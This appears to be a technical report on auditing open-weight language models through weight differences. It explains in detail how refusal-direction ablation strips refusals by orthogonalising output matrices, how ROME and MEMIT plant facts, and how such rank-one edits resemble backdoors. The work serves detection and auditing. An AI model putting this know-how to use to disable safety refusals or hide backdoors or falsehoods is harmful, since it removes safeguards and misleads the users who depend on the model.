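# Refusal-Direction Ablation and Other Benign Low-Rank Weight Edits That Look Like Tampering

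## What a weight difference shows, and what "benign" means here

Refusal-direction ablation, usually called abliteration, edits a language model so that it stops refusing requests. The editor changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so that the model can no longer produce the internal signal that drives its refusals. This needs no retraining. People who distribute such models usually announce the edit, often in the model's name, but it leaves a trace in the weights that looks much like secret tampering. Several other openly announced edits leave similar traces.

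The resemblance matters because anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and upload the result to a hub such as Hugging Face. In July 2025, more than 3,000 altered versions of a single model, Llama-2 7B, were available there, according to *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025). Abliterated models make up a growing part of these uploads. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of them in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story carried by WXXI News. These are counts of listings, and one edited model can appear several times in different file formats, so the number of distinct edits is probably smaller.

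Part of the growth comes from automation. Heretic, a program that the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released in November 2025, carries out the whole edit with almost no user input. Version 2.0 extended the edits beyond refusals, adding options for reducing repetitive, padded and flattering replies. On 28 November 2026, Weidmann archived the project, ended its development and named no successor, according to the Turkish technology outlet DonanımHaber's article *Yapay zekâ araçlarındaki sansürü kaldıran Heretic'in geliştiricisi evinde ölü bulundu*. Archiving made the code repository read-only but did not affect the thousands of models that people had already made with the program.

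### The auditor's subtraction

Suppose an auditor wants to find out what an uploader changed in a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) whose page on a model hub describes it as a version of a well-known model. Asking the model questions reveals only the behaviour those questions bring out. This would miss a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is in the input, unless somebody guessed the trigger. The training data might reveal the trigger, but uploaders rarely publish it. Zhong and Raghunathan similarly object that methods that study activations, the numbers inside a model while it processes text, find only behaviours that occur in the texts the researcher runs. An auditor can inspect the weights in full without choosing any inputs.

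The auditor subtracts the weights of a trusted copy of the original (the reference model) from those of the checkpoint being examined (the candidate), one matrix at a time. Each result is a weight difference, written ΔW, and is zero where the uploader changed nothing.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back into it. Researchers call this list the residual stream. In Llama-2 7B, the list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

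Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Each part ends in a matrix that maps its result to the width of the stream, called the output projection in attention and the down-projection in the MLP. Everything a layer adds to the stream passes through one of these two matrices, so an edit to either one changes the stream directly. Zhong and Raghunathan examine them for that reason, and Hurtado (2026) uses the same pair in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, a study of how to recognise abliterated checkpoints.

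### Rank, singular values and E1

For Llama-2 7B, the subtraction yields 64 such matrices, and each attention matrix holds nearly 17 million differences. Reading these individually reveals little. A more useful measure is rank, the number of independent directions the change involves.

A rank-one weight change ΔW is the product of one column vector and one row vector. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 1) gives the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). Its output is always a multiple of the column, and the multiple is the dot product of the row and the input. The input (1, 0) gives three times the column, and the input (1, −3) gives zero, because 3 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = 0. Adding ΔW to a weight matrix therefore adds the column to the output in proportion to the dot product of the input and the row.

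A rank-two matrix is a sum of two rank-one matrices that cannot be reduced to one, and higher ranks follow the same pattern. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest. The strength of a piece is its singular value, written σ, and its column and row directions are its singular vectors. The column directions of different pieces are at right angles to each other, as are the row directions. For the two matrices that feed the residual stream, the column directions are directions in the stream, so the top column direction of ΔW is the one in which the edit pushes the stream hardest.

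The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries, which gives a natural measure of concentration. Rank-one energy, or E1, is the share that belongs to the strongest piece:

E1 = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), the squared entries are 9, 1, 36 and 4, which sum to 50. The matrix has rank one, so σ₁² is also 50, and E1 is 50/50 = 1.

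The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) stretches the input (1, 1) to (3, 3), three times its length, and leaves the input (1, −1) unchanged. Its singular values are 3 and 1, so E1 is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. The denominator matches the sum of the squared entries, 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. Although this matrix has rank two, nine tenths of the change lies along one direction.

The second example shows why auditors prefer E1 to a plain count of rank. Saving a model at lower precision adds small rounding errors to every entry, which can raise the rank of a one-direction edit to the maximum while barely changing E1. But E1 does not measure the size of an edit, since multiplying every entry of ΔW by a thousandth leaves it unchanged. A high E1 can therefore come from a drastic edit or from one with hardly any effect.

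E1 also depends on the width of the matrix. It can never fall below 0.5 in a two-by-two matrix, but it would be about 0.0002 in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix if the change were spread perfectly evenly. A value of 0.5 in a real model means that one direction out of thousands accounts for as much of the change as all the others together. Hurtado computes E1 for both kinds of matrix in the middle layers and averages the results to get one figure for the checkpoint.

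### Why a concentrated difference arouses suspicion

The usual reasoning runs as follows. Broad retraining teaches a model many things, so it spreads the change over many directions, whereas somebody with one specific purpose makes a concentrated change. The mathematics of training gives this some support. When a model learns from a single token, plain gradient descent changes each matrix by a rank-one amount. The column is the direction in which the matrix's output ought to have moved, and the row is the input that the matrix received. Training on a varied collection of text adds up a very large number of these small pieces, and if they point in unrelated directions the sum spreads out. If they keep pointing the same way, the sum stays close to rank one. (Optimisers in common use rescale the updates entry by entry, which blurs the picture.)

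Zhong and Raghunathan give evidence that the strongest directions do carry meaning. They build on earlier work on safety training, in which activations moved most along the top singular vectors of the weight difference. One of their case studies used a model that other researchers had deliberately poisoned to comply with malicious requests only when a trigger was present. A single direction from the ΔW of one attention output matrix cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether the request was harmful or harmless. They found this direction without any examples of the trigger, which an auditor would not have. However, it was the twelfth-strongest direction in its matrix, and E1 measures only the strongest, so a low E1 is weak reassurance.

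Zhong and Raghunathan applied the same technique to versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama that large developers had openly trained to follow instructions, and found nothing sinister. The top directions included ones for solving mathematical problems, using emoji, and writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. These directions show what training emphasised, but the algebra cannot determine whether an emphasis is innocent.

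The rule that retraining spreads the change also has exceptions. Hurtado retrained all the weights of six Qwen models, and E1 stayed high even as the models stopped refusing. This may be because the change is a sum of rank-one pieces. If all the examples teach one lesson, such as "comply", the pieces' columns may line up even though their rows differ. Six models from one family are not enough to show how common this is, but they do show that a high E1 doesn't prove the weights were edited directly.

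The measure also flags ordinary public models. Hurtado collected 37 models with alterations unrelated to safety: 26 further trained on instructions, 9 merges (models made by combining the weights of several others) and 2 that he classes separately as instruction-tuned. A threshold of 0.5 or more on E1 flagged 90% of the 57 uncensored models in his comparison, but also 22% of these 37. The sample is small and not a random draw from the hub. If the rate held for the 3,000 versions of Llama-2 7B, though, an auditor would have to explain more than 600 ordinary models.

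A high E1 value does not even show whether safety went up or down. As a control, Hurtado took an abliterated model and applied a defence that trains refusal back in. The defended model's refusal rate was 1.0, compared with 0.12 without the defence, and its E1 was also 1.0. Some of that concentration might come from the earlier ablation, depending on which checkpoint served as the reference. Hurtado still concludes that E1 responds to any low-rank edit, whether the edit raises or lowers safety.

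The choice of reference checkpoint alone can change E1. An abliterated version of Qwen3 had an E1 of 1.0 when Hurtado compared it with the instruction-following release it was made from. Against the earlier, pretrained version, E1 fell to 0.77 because the difference also included the publisher's instruction training. ΔW depends on both checkpoints, so an auditor who picks the wrong reference attributes one party's changes to another.

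### Three questions inside "benign"

Concentration alone settles little, so auditors use other means to sort flagged models into benign and malicious. Hurtado counts an edit as benign if it is public and unrelated to safety, so an abliterated model is never benign under that definition, however openly its maker labels it. A reader who cares mainly about concealment would draw the line elsewhere, because an uploader who puts "abliterated" in the model's name has not hidden the edit. These definitions differ because people use "benign" to answer three separate questions.

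An auditor can most easily check whether the distributor declared the edit, by reading the model's page to see if it mentions the change that ΔW reveals. A distributor may fail to mention an edit out of carelessness, for instance after repairing a fault in how the model handles one token, so an undeclared edit doesn't prove bad intent.

The next question is whether the edit hides a function, meaning a behaviour that users would not learn about from the description or from normal use. A backdoor is a clear example. Another is a planted falsehood, where someone has changed the weights so that the model repeats a chosen false claim. A declared edit can still hide a function, since an uploader can truthfully announce that a model is abliterated and not mention a trigger added at the same time. An undeclared edit does not necessarily hide one, as the silent repair shows.

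Whether the effects are harmless is a separate question, and the answer depends on who uses the model and for what. Abliterated models are a good example because their function is public. WXXI News reports that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. It also quotes Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, on legitimate uses such as catching criminals and cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre, adds that police may use altered models to simulate possible terrorist attacks. People disagree about whether hubs should carry such models at all, but neither side's argument depends on the models having a hidden function.

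Harmlessness also differs from refusal. Hurtado's main labels come from Qwen3Guard, an automated judge that marked whether each model refused harmful prompts. When he had a different judge score the answers of 59 models for harmful content, the two judges disagreed on four. Three complied with the requests without writing anything the second judge counted as harmful, and the fourth, a reasoning model, showed the opposite pattern. Four cases are few, but they are consistent with willingness to answer and harm in the answer being distinct properties.

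In this report, a benign edit is one that its distributor has declared and that has no hidden function. A benign edit isn't necessarily safe, since an abliterated model can meet this definition and still help someone build a bomb. A model with a covert backdoor is not benign, even if it refuses every dangerous request that lacks the trigger. The declaration can simply be read, but the absence of a hidden function is harder to verify. A hub that forbids uncensored models can act on the label alone, but one that permits them still has to check whether the announced ablation accounts for all of ΔW, which requires knowing exactly what an ablation does to a weight matrix.

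## Refusal-direction ablation as a change of weights

The edit grew out of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. In each model they found one direction in the residual stream that controlled refusal. When they erased it while the model ran, the model answered harmful requests it had refused before. When they added it, the model refused harmless requests. For example, a Gemma model asked how yoga benefits physical health replied that such information could be dangerous.

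These models are now old, and Arditi and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for larger or later ones. They also showed how to make the erasure permanent by changing the weights, and an auditor finds that change in ΔW.

### A direction from two averages

To find the direction, a researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and records the residual stream at the same layer and the same point in the text each time. Averaging the recordings gives one vector for the harmful set, μ, and one for the harmless set, ν. The refusal direction r is their difference divided by its own length, written with double bars, so that r has length one:

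r = (μ − ν) / ‖μ − ν‖

Suppose the stream held only two numbers, with harmful average μ = (4, 5) and harmless average ν = (1, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product rᵀx measures how far a stream vector x extends along r. It is 6.4 for μ and 1.4 for ν.

The difference in average activations between the two sets of requests reflects everything that separates them, including topic and phrasing. Arditi and colleagues therefore tested candidate vectors by their effect on refusal and kept one per model. They left open what the direction represents, since it could represent harm or danger and affect refusal only as a consequence.

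Refusal is a varied behaviour, so its dependence on one direction is surprising. Part of the cause may be that refusal training is repetitive. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, examined a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Training on the first token of a reply pushes the model's last activation towards the vector that the model uses to score that token. If nearly every refusal in the training data opens with "I'm sorry", nearly every push is in the same direction.

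Labunets measures this with stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For a single matrix, this equals 1/E1. For the matrix that records which token opens each refusal, stable rank is one divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common token. If 80% of refusals start with the same token, the stable rank is 1.25 and E1 is 0.8. If ten opening tokens are equally common, the stable rank is 10. When the openings were more varied, the model's activations had a higher stable rank, and erasing a single direction removed less of the refusal. These results come from one small model, and some of the evidence comes from fine-tuning on synthetic data.

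### More than one dimension

Later researchers found that refusal involves more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found cones of directions that all influence refusal. A cone is the set of directions formed by mixing a few basis directions in non-negative amounts. Every model they tested had such cones with up to five dimensions, but more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the dimension rose, especially in the smaller models.

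Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that erasing one direction can weaken another at right angles to it in later layers, because the layers in between do not act linearly. Under the stricter condition that erasing either direction must leave the other's presence in the activations unchanged, they still found several directions that affected refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer, and computed a separate direction for each. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Adding any of them raised refusals in much the same way, but removing them had more selective effects. Removing the safety direction made refusals of harmful requests collapse, but the model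 still refused about 30% to 50% of incomplete or unsupported requests.

However, *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety study, found that refusal was effectively one-dimensional across languages in three models. For the languages in its fourth tier, the main direction hardly separated harmful from harmless requests, which the study attributes to the models failing to recognize the harm.

The rank of a weight edit depends on how many directions the editor removes. If refusal occupies five dimensions of a model's activation space and the editor removes only one, ΔW still has rank one.

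### From erasing a direction to editing a matrix

Erasing r from a stream vector x means subtracting the part of x that lies along r. That part is r multiplied by the number rᵀx, so the new vector is

x′ = x − r(rᵀx)

Because r has length one, rᵀr = 1, and so rᵀx′ = rᵀx − rᵀx = 0. Nothing remains along r.

Doing this while the model runs means intervening after every addition to the stream, for every token. An editor can get the same effect by changing the weights once. Let W be a matrix that writes to the stream: it receives an input t from inside the layer and adds Wt. Erasing r from that output gives Wt − r rᵀWt, which equals (W − r rᵀW)t. The matrix

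W′ = W − r rᵀW

therefore does the erasing by itself. Arditi and colleagues call this weight orthogonalisation, because every column of W′ is at right angles to r. Whatever input W′ receives, it cannot write along r.

The two methods match. Suppose the stream x has no component along r just before a layer adds Wt. Erasure at run time turns x + Wt into x + Wt − r rᵀ(x + Wt). Since rᵀx = 0, this simplifies to x + W′t, which is what the edited matrix produces with no intervention. The result also has no component along r, so the same reasoning applies to every later addition in the model.

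The residual stream begins as the token's embedding, the vector the model looks up for that token, so the editor has to orthogonalise the embedding matrix too. Arditi and colleagues list everything else that writes to the stream: positional embeddings where a model has them, the attention and MLP output matrices, and any constant terms added to those outputs. If the editor orthogonalises all of these, measurements of the run-time intervention also describe the edited model.

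In practice the match is often incomplete. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares removal methods using the Heretic program, which edits the attention output projection and the MLP down-projection in each layer. The difference-in-means version does not edit the embedding matrix, so token embeddings can still have a component along r.

In some architectures the equivalence fails even when the editor covers every matrix. Young notes that Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3.1 rescale each coordinate of a module's output before adding it to the stream. Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8) and the module's output is (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to r. If the model multiplies the second coordinate by 2, the stream receives (0.8, −1.2), whose dot product with r is −0.48, so part of the refusal direction has returned. The rescaling doesn't change the weight difference ΔW, so an ablation can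 look complete in ΔW when it is only partial in the stream.

### The trace in ΔW

Subtracting the reference matrix from the edited one leaves

ΔW = W′ − W = −r rᵀW = −r(Wᵀr)ᵀ

The change to W is the column r times the row −(Wᵀr)ᵀ. It has rank one as long as the original W wrote anything along r. A nonzero column times a nonzero row has a single nonzero singular value, the product of their lengths. Since r has length one, that value here is ‖Wᵀr‖. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), which concerns screening small add-on updates to image generators for child sexual abuse material, contains a short proof of this rule. The same proof shows that singular vectors have no fixed sign, so an auditor who recovers the column may get r or −r.

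Since ΔW has only one nonzero singular value, E1 is 1. An editor may remove only a fraction λ of the component along r, which gives ΔW = −λ r rᵀW, but E1 is still 1 because it does not depend on scale. The edited matrix satisfies rᵀW′ = (1 − λ)rᵀW, so comparing its component along r with the original's gives λ. At λ = 1 that component is zero, and above 1 its sign is reversed.

Take a small example with two-dimensional inputs and outputs. Let W have rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let r = (0.6, 0.8) as before. Then rᵀW = (0.6 × 2, 0.8 × 1) = (1.2, 0.8). Multiplying the column r by this row and changing the sign gives

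ΔW = −[[0.72, 0.48], [0.96, 0.64]]

where each inner pair of brackets holds one row. The second row is 4/3 of the first, as rank one requires. The singular value is the length of (1.2, 0.8), or √2.08 ≈ 1.44, and the four squared entries also add up to 2.08, so E1 = 1. The edited matrix W′ has rows (1.28, −0.48) and (−0.96, 0.36). For the input (1, 1), the original matrix writes (2, 1), which reaches 2 units along r. The edited matrix writes (0.8, −0.6), which reaches 0.

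Two features of this trace are more specific than a high E1. One is that the column is the same in every matrix. An editor who removes one direction from both output matrices in all 32 layers of Llama-2 7B leaves 64 weight differences whose top column directions agree up to sign. Unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so agreement on that scale does not happen by chance. (Some editors use a separate direction for each layer. The attention and MLP matrices within a layer then still agree with each other.)

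The row factor differs from matrix to matrix, but the editor does not choose it freely. It must be proportional to Wᵀr, the combination of the matrix's original weights that wrote along r. An auditor can test this without running the model by multiplying the transposed reference matrix by the top column direction of ΔW and comparing the result with the top row direction. After a plain ablation, the two directions match up to sign. A column times an arbitrary row would also have an E1 of 1 but would almost certainly fail this test.

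None of this measures how far the model's behaviour changed. Arditi and colleagues tested their edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, with each model's default instructions in place. Although the algebra of the edit is identical in both models, an automatic classifier counted 79.2% of attempts as successful for the edited Qwen 7B but only 22.6% for the edited Llama-2 7B.

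### How large the edit is

The size of a matrix here means the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For ΔW that is ‖Wᵀr‖, which depends on how strongly W writes along r. If each of 4,096 perpendicular directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream were removed from W in a separate edit, the edits together would remove everything W can write, so their squared sizes would add up to the squared size of W. The average squared size of an edit is therefore 1/4,096 that of W, which makes a typical edit 1/√4096 = 1/64 the size of W, or about 1.6%.

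The edit's size relative to the matrix depends on the model's width. Wollschläger and colleagues give 1,536 dimensions for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where a typical edit is 2.6% of the matrix, and 5,120 for the 14B version, where it is 1.4%. In the two-dimensional example the edit was 64% of W because it removed one of only two dimensions.

Real matrices write more strongly along some directions than others. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues identified eight attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction. An output matrix that writes twice as strongly along r as along an average direction would change by 3.1% instead of 1.6%. In layers with little part in refusal, the change could be well below 1.6%.

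The edit's small size is consistent with the modest side effects that Arditi and colleagues measured. The edited models lost less than one percent on average on most general benchmarks. Qwen 7B was an exception, falling from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell for every model, possibly because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse. But an edit's size is generally a poor guide to its effect, since this small one removes most refusals.

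### What 16-bit storage does to it

The arithmetic so far has been exact, but saving W′ to a file rounds each entry to the nearest value the format can store. Young worked with models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps about eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring values differ by 0.4% to 0.8% of the number being stored. The typical rounding error, averaged over a matrix, is roughly 0.15% of the size of the weights.

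That is about a tenth of a 1.6% edit. Since E1 uses squares, the rounding error makes up about a hundredth of the squared size of ΔW, and E1 drops from 1 to about 0.99. The other common 16-bit format, float16, keeps three more binary digits, so its errors are eight times smaller and E1 stays above 0.999. These are estimates for an edit of typical size. In a matrix that writes little along r, the edit is smaller but the rounding steps are the same, so rounding lowers E1 more.

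*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) argues that any rank measure should be reported with its value for pure noise. For random noise in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, E1 is about 0.001, so an E1 of 0.99 is far above the noise baseline.

A stable rank far from the noise value does not show that the right base model was subtracted. The same paper describes an instruction-trained OLMo 2 checkpoint whose obvious base model is not its parent and does not share its starting weights. The stable rank of their difference was still 4.4 times lower than noise would give, much as it was for the real update. Computing the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights easily reveals the mistake. An ablation would be hidden in such a difference, because subtracting unrelated weights leaves a ΔW larger than W, and a typical edit would make up only about 0.01% of its squared size.

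### Variants that depart from the textbook form

Most variants try to remove more refusal or do less damage to the rest of the model, and some do this without changing the form of ΔW. One refinement removes the part of r that lies along the average harmless activation, since ordinary behaviour depends on that part. The result is a single direction, so ΔW still has rank one, but its column no longer equals the plain difference of averages. An auditor who computes the unrefined r from prompts and compares it with the column should expect a cosine similarity somewhat below 1.

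Young gives the ranks for methods in current use. The last column gives the lowest possible E1 for a matrix of rank k, which is 1/k.

| Method | Rank of the edit as stored | Lowest possible E1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one direction | 1 | 1 |
| One direction, row norms restored | 3 | 0.33 |
| Several directions, row norms restored | 6 | 0.17 |
| Arbitrary-Rank Ablation | 50 | 0.02 |

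The simplest extension is to remove several directions. If the columns of R are k perpendicular directions of unit length, the edit is ΔW = −R RᵀW, which generally has rank k. The method that Young tested groups harmful requests with a self-organising map, a kind of neural network used for clustering, and derives a direction from each of several clusters. The reasoning is that different kinds of harm may trigger refusal along different directions, which a single average represents badly.

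How far E1 falls depends on the matrix. If W writes along four directions equally strongly and for unrelated inputs, E1 is 0.25, and the edit is twice the size of a typical single-direction edit. If the edit has three squared singular values in the ratio 8:1:1, E1 is 0.8. The edit's strongest column direction is the mixture of the chosen directions that W writes most strongly, so it varies from matrix to matrix. The columns of all the edits lie in the same k-dimensional space, but an auditor who compares only the strongest direction from each matrix could miss this pattern.

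Removing r from W changes the lengths of its rows. Each row produces one coordinate of the output, so this shifts the scale of the activations that later layers receive. To restore the lengths, the norm-preserving method divides each row by its length, removes r, and then rescales every row to its original length. In the two-dimensional example, the original row lengths are 2 and 1, and the new matrix has rows (1.6, −1.2) and (−0.8, 0.6). The weight difference now has rows (−0.4, −1.2) and (−0.8, −0.4), which are not multiples of each other, so its rank is two. E1 is 0.87. The rescaling also brings back some of what the ablation removed, and the new matrix writes along r at 28% of the original strength.

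In a large model the effect on E1 almost vanishes. With 4,096 coordinates, removing r changes the length of a typical row by about 0.03%, so the correction that restores it is about 2% as large as the edit. E1 stays above 0.999 if the rows are about equally long and r is spread evenly over the coordinates. But the correction differs for nearly every row, so the exact result has full rank. Heretic stores a rank-three approximation, which is where the figure in the table comes from, so it preserves the row norms only approximately. A refusal direction concentrated in a few coordinates would need a larger correction, but even a single entry of 0.5 in r leaves E1 at about 0.99.

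The column direction shifts more than E1 does. Because the method removes r from rows of equal length and then rescales them, the column direction of ΔW is close to r with each entry multiplied by the length of its row. In the example, the top column direction is about (0.85, 0.53), and its cosine similarity with r is 0.93. If the row lengths in a real matrix varied by a fifth around their average, the cosine similarity would be about 0.98. Row lengths differ between matrices, so the column directions would be similar across the model but not identical.

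Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, the default in Heretic 2.0, does not use a refusal direction. It fits a separate change to each weight matrix, moving the outputs for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones while keeping the harmless outputs where they were. Heretic stores each change as a product of two thin matrices, one with 50 columns and the other with 50 rows, which caps its rank at 50, or 1.2% of the directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream. But the method does not force the changes to different weight matrices to share a column direction, and no formula relates their rows to the reference weights, so the tests that confirm a textbook ablation do not apply. For a model edited this way, the label "abliterated" implies little about ΔW except that its rank was at most 50 before rounding. An update trained for an entirely different purpose can also have a rank that low.

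## Planted facts and backdoors that take the same form

An ablation changes a weight matrix by the product of one column and one row. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a well-known method for changing a single fact in a language model, makes a change of the same form. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. After one such edit, a model that had placed the Space Needle in Seattle places it in Paris. The edit is unrelated to refusal, but its E1 is 1.

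### How one fact goes into one matrix

Meng and colleagues first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. They scrambled the model's representation of the subject's name in 1,000 factual statements, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored one internal component at a time. Restoring the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject's name helped most, raising the probability by up to 6.6 points. Restoring attention at the same token raised it by 1.6 points.

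This led them to treat the MLP down-projection W as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the input to W at the subject's last token. The value is the output Wk, which is added to the residual stream and used by later layers to complete the sentence. To change the fact, the editor optimises a new value v to make the new answer likely, with a penalty for disturbing how the model completes the phrase "[subject] is a". The editor averages k over about 50 short random texts that end in the subject's name, so that the edit does not depend on one context.

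The update is then

ΔW = (v − Wk) qᵀ / (qᵀk), where q = C⁻¹k

The column v − Wk is the desired output minus the current one. The row q is the key k adjusted by a matrix C, which is estimated from Wikipedia text and describes the inputs W usually receives. Multiplying ΔW by k gives v − Wk, because the two factors qᵀk cancel. The edited matrix therefore maps k to Wk + (v − Wk) = v.

The adjustment by C protects other facts. Suppose inputs have two numbers and vary much more in the first than in the second, so that C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. For the key k = (1, 1), q is (0.25, 1), and dividing by qᵀk = 1.25 gives the row (0.2, 0.8). An ordinary input such as (2, 0) then receives 0.4 of the change. Without C, the row would be (0.5, 0.5) and the same input would receive all of it. The adjustment also makes the edit larger, because the row (0.2, 0.8) is about 17% longer than (0.5, 0.5).

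Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 10,000 question-and-answer records, one edit at a time. GPT-2 XL gave the target answer to 22.2% of the questions before editing and 99.8% afterwards.

### Many facts at once

ROME works badly when it is applied many times. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) applied it 10,000 times in a row to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The model then gave only 21.0% of the new answers, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. The paper's new method, MEMIT, writes all the facts together. With MEMIT, the model gave 96.7% of the new answers, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was almost unchanged at 26.6%.

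For N facts, MEMIT places the N keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the N wanted changes in output as the columns of a matrix R. The update to one MLP matrix is

ΔW = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

Here C again summarises the usual inputs, scaled up (typically by 15,000) to balance the old associations against the new ones. With a single fact, the formula reduces to the column of wanted change times the row q, divided by 1 + qᵀk. This is the ROME update with a slightly larger divisor, so the edit produces most of the wanted change instead of all of it.

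MEMIT also spreads the change roughly equally over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), because smaller changes to each matrix disturb the model less.

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, use the fact that the rank of a MEMIT update generally equals N, the number of edited facts. R and K each have N columns, and ΔW has rank N as long as no column of either matrix is a linear combination of the others. Such a combination is very unlikely to occur by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. An auditor who finds a rank-12 change in an MLP matrix can therefore guess that the edit changed 12 facts.

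The rank cannot exceed the width of the matrix, so the 10,000 facts in GPT-J, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, would not show up as a rank of 10,000. The auditor also has to count only the singular values that are clearly above rounding noise. MEMIT builds each key from the subject's name and not from the relation, so two facts about the same person have nearly identical keys, and the second may add only a weak component. The rank is then closer to the number of subjects than the number of facts.

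E1 falls as the number of planted facts rises, reaching 0.1 for ten equally strong and unrelated facts. A threshold of 0.5 that catches an edit planting one fact would miss an edit that plants ten.

The rows can reveal the subjects of the edited facts as well as their number. Sun and colleagues multiply ΔW by C to undo the adjustment, which leaves rows that are mixtures of the original keys. They then use the unedited model to compute a key for each subject on a list of candidates, and rank the candidates by how much of each key lies in the space those rows span. After 100 edits to Llama 3 8B, the top 100 candidates included 99% of the edited subjects, and 96% when the list held ten million names. This works because a subject's key barely depends on the words around it. They present the method as a privacy risk, since some editors use these methods to erase personal data. An auditor could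 use it to learn whom an edit concerns, if the list includes the right name. Sun and colleagues also propose a defence that disguises the rows, so an unsuccessful search does not prove that nobody edited a fact.

### Corrections and backdoors

These formulas do not depend on whether the new fact is true. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of updating a model that names Olaf Scholz as chancellor of Germany so that it names Friedrich Merz. An edit that inserted an invented name instead would have the same rank, and its row would depend on the same subject. Meng and colleagues designed MEMIT partly to replace obsolete information and to let companies add specialised knowledge about their products. Such a correction is benign in this report's sense if the distributor declares it and it does nothing else.

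Youssef and colleagues also warn that the same methods can inject misinformation, bias and backdoors, and they cite published work in which a single malicious edit was enough to bias a model or draw unethical replies from it. A backdoor of this type has the same algebraic form as a planted fact. The row matches the internal representation of a trigger instead of a person's name, and the column pushes the model towards the behaviour the attacker wants. Not every backdoor looks like this. The one Zhong and Raghunathan examined came from training and did not dominate its matrix.

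### Five points of comparison

| | Refusal ablation | One-fact edit (ROME) | Batch edit (MEMIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices changed | Attention and MLP output matrices, up to 64 in Llama-2 7B, sometimes also the embedding | One MLP matrix | One MLP matrix per edited layer, six in GPT-J |
| Layers | Most or all | One in the middle | A range, 3 to 8 in GPT-J |
| Column direction | The same in every matrix, or at least within each layer | Only one matrix, so nothing to compare | Similar across the edited layers |
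| Inputs that activate the row | Any input for which the matrix used to write along the removed direction | The subject's key | The keys of all edited subjects |
| Size | About 1.6% of the matrix in a 4,096-dimensional stream | No fixed limit; can dominate the matrix | Kept small by spreading |

The number of changed matrices is the easiest of these to check. If the uploader kept the original file format, the subtraction gives exact zeros for every matrix the edit did not change, so a ROME edit leaves a single nonzero matrix, while an ablation leaves many. Ablating a mixture-of-experts model changes even more matrices, because each layer holds many parallel MLPs. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes an ablation of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model of this type, that edits every expert's matrix separately but with the same direction, so the column is the same in every expert. If the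 uploader also fine-tuned the model, the zeros disappear and the auditor has to rely on the other rows of the table.

The layer where an edit appears is weak evidence by itself. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, so an auditor cannot expect to find a planted fact in one particular layer.

A repeated column also does not by itself identify an ablation, because MEMIT can produce a similar pattern. At each layer, MEMIT sets the column for a fact to a fraction of the change still missing at the last edited layer. If the layers in between did not alter that change, the columns would point in exactly the same direction in all six GPT-J layers. They do alter it somewhat, so the columns should be similar but not identical. Unlike an ablation, MEMIT leaves the attention matrices unchanged.

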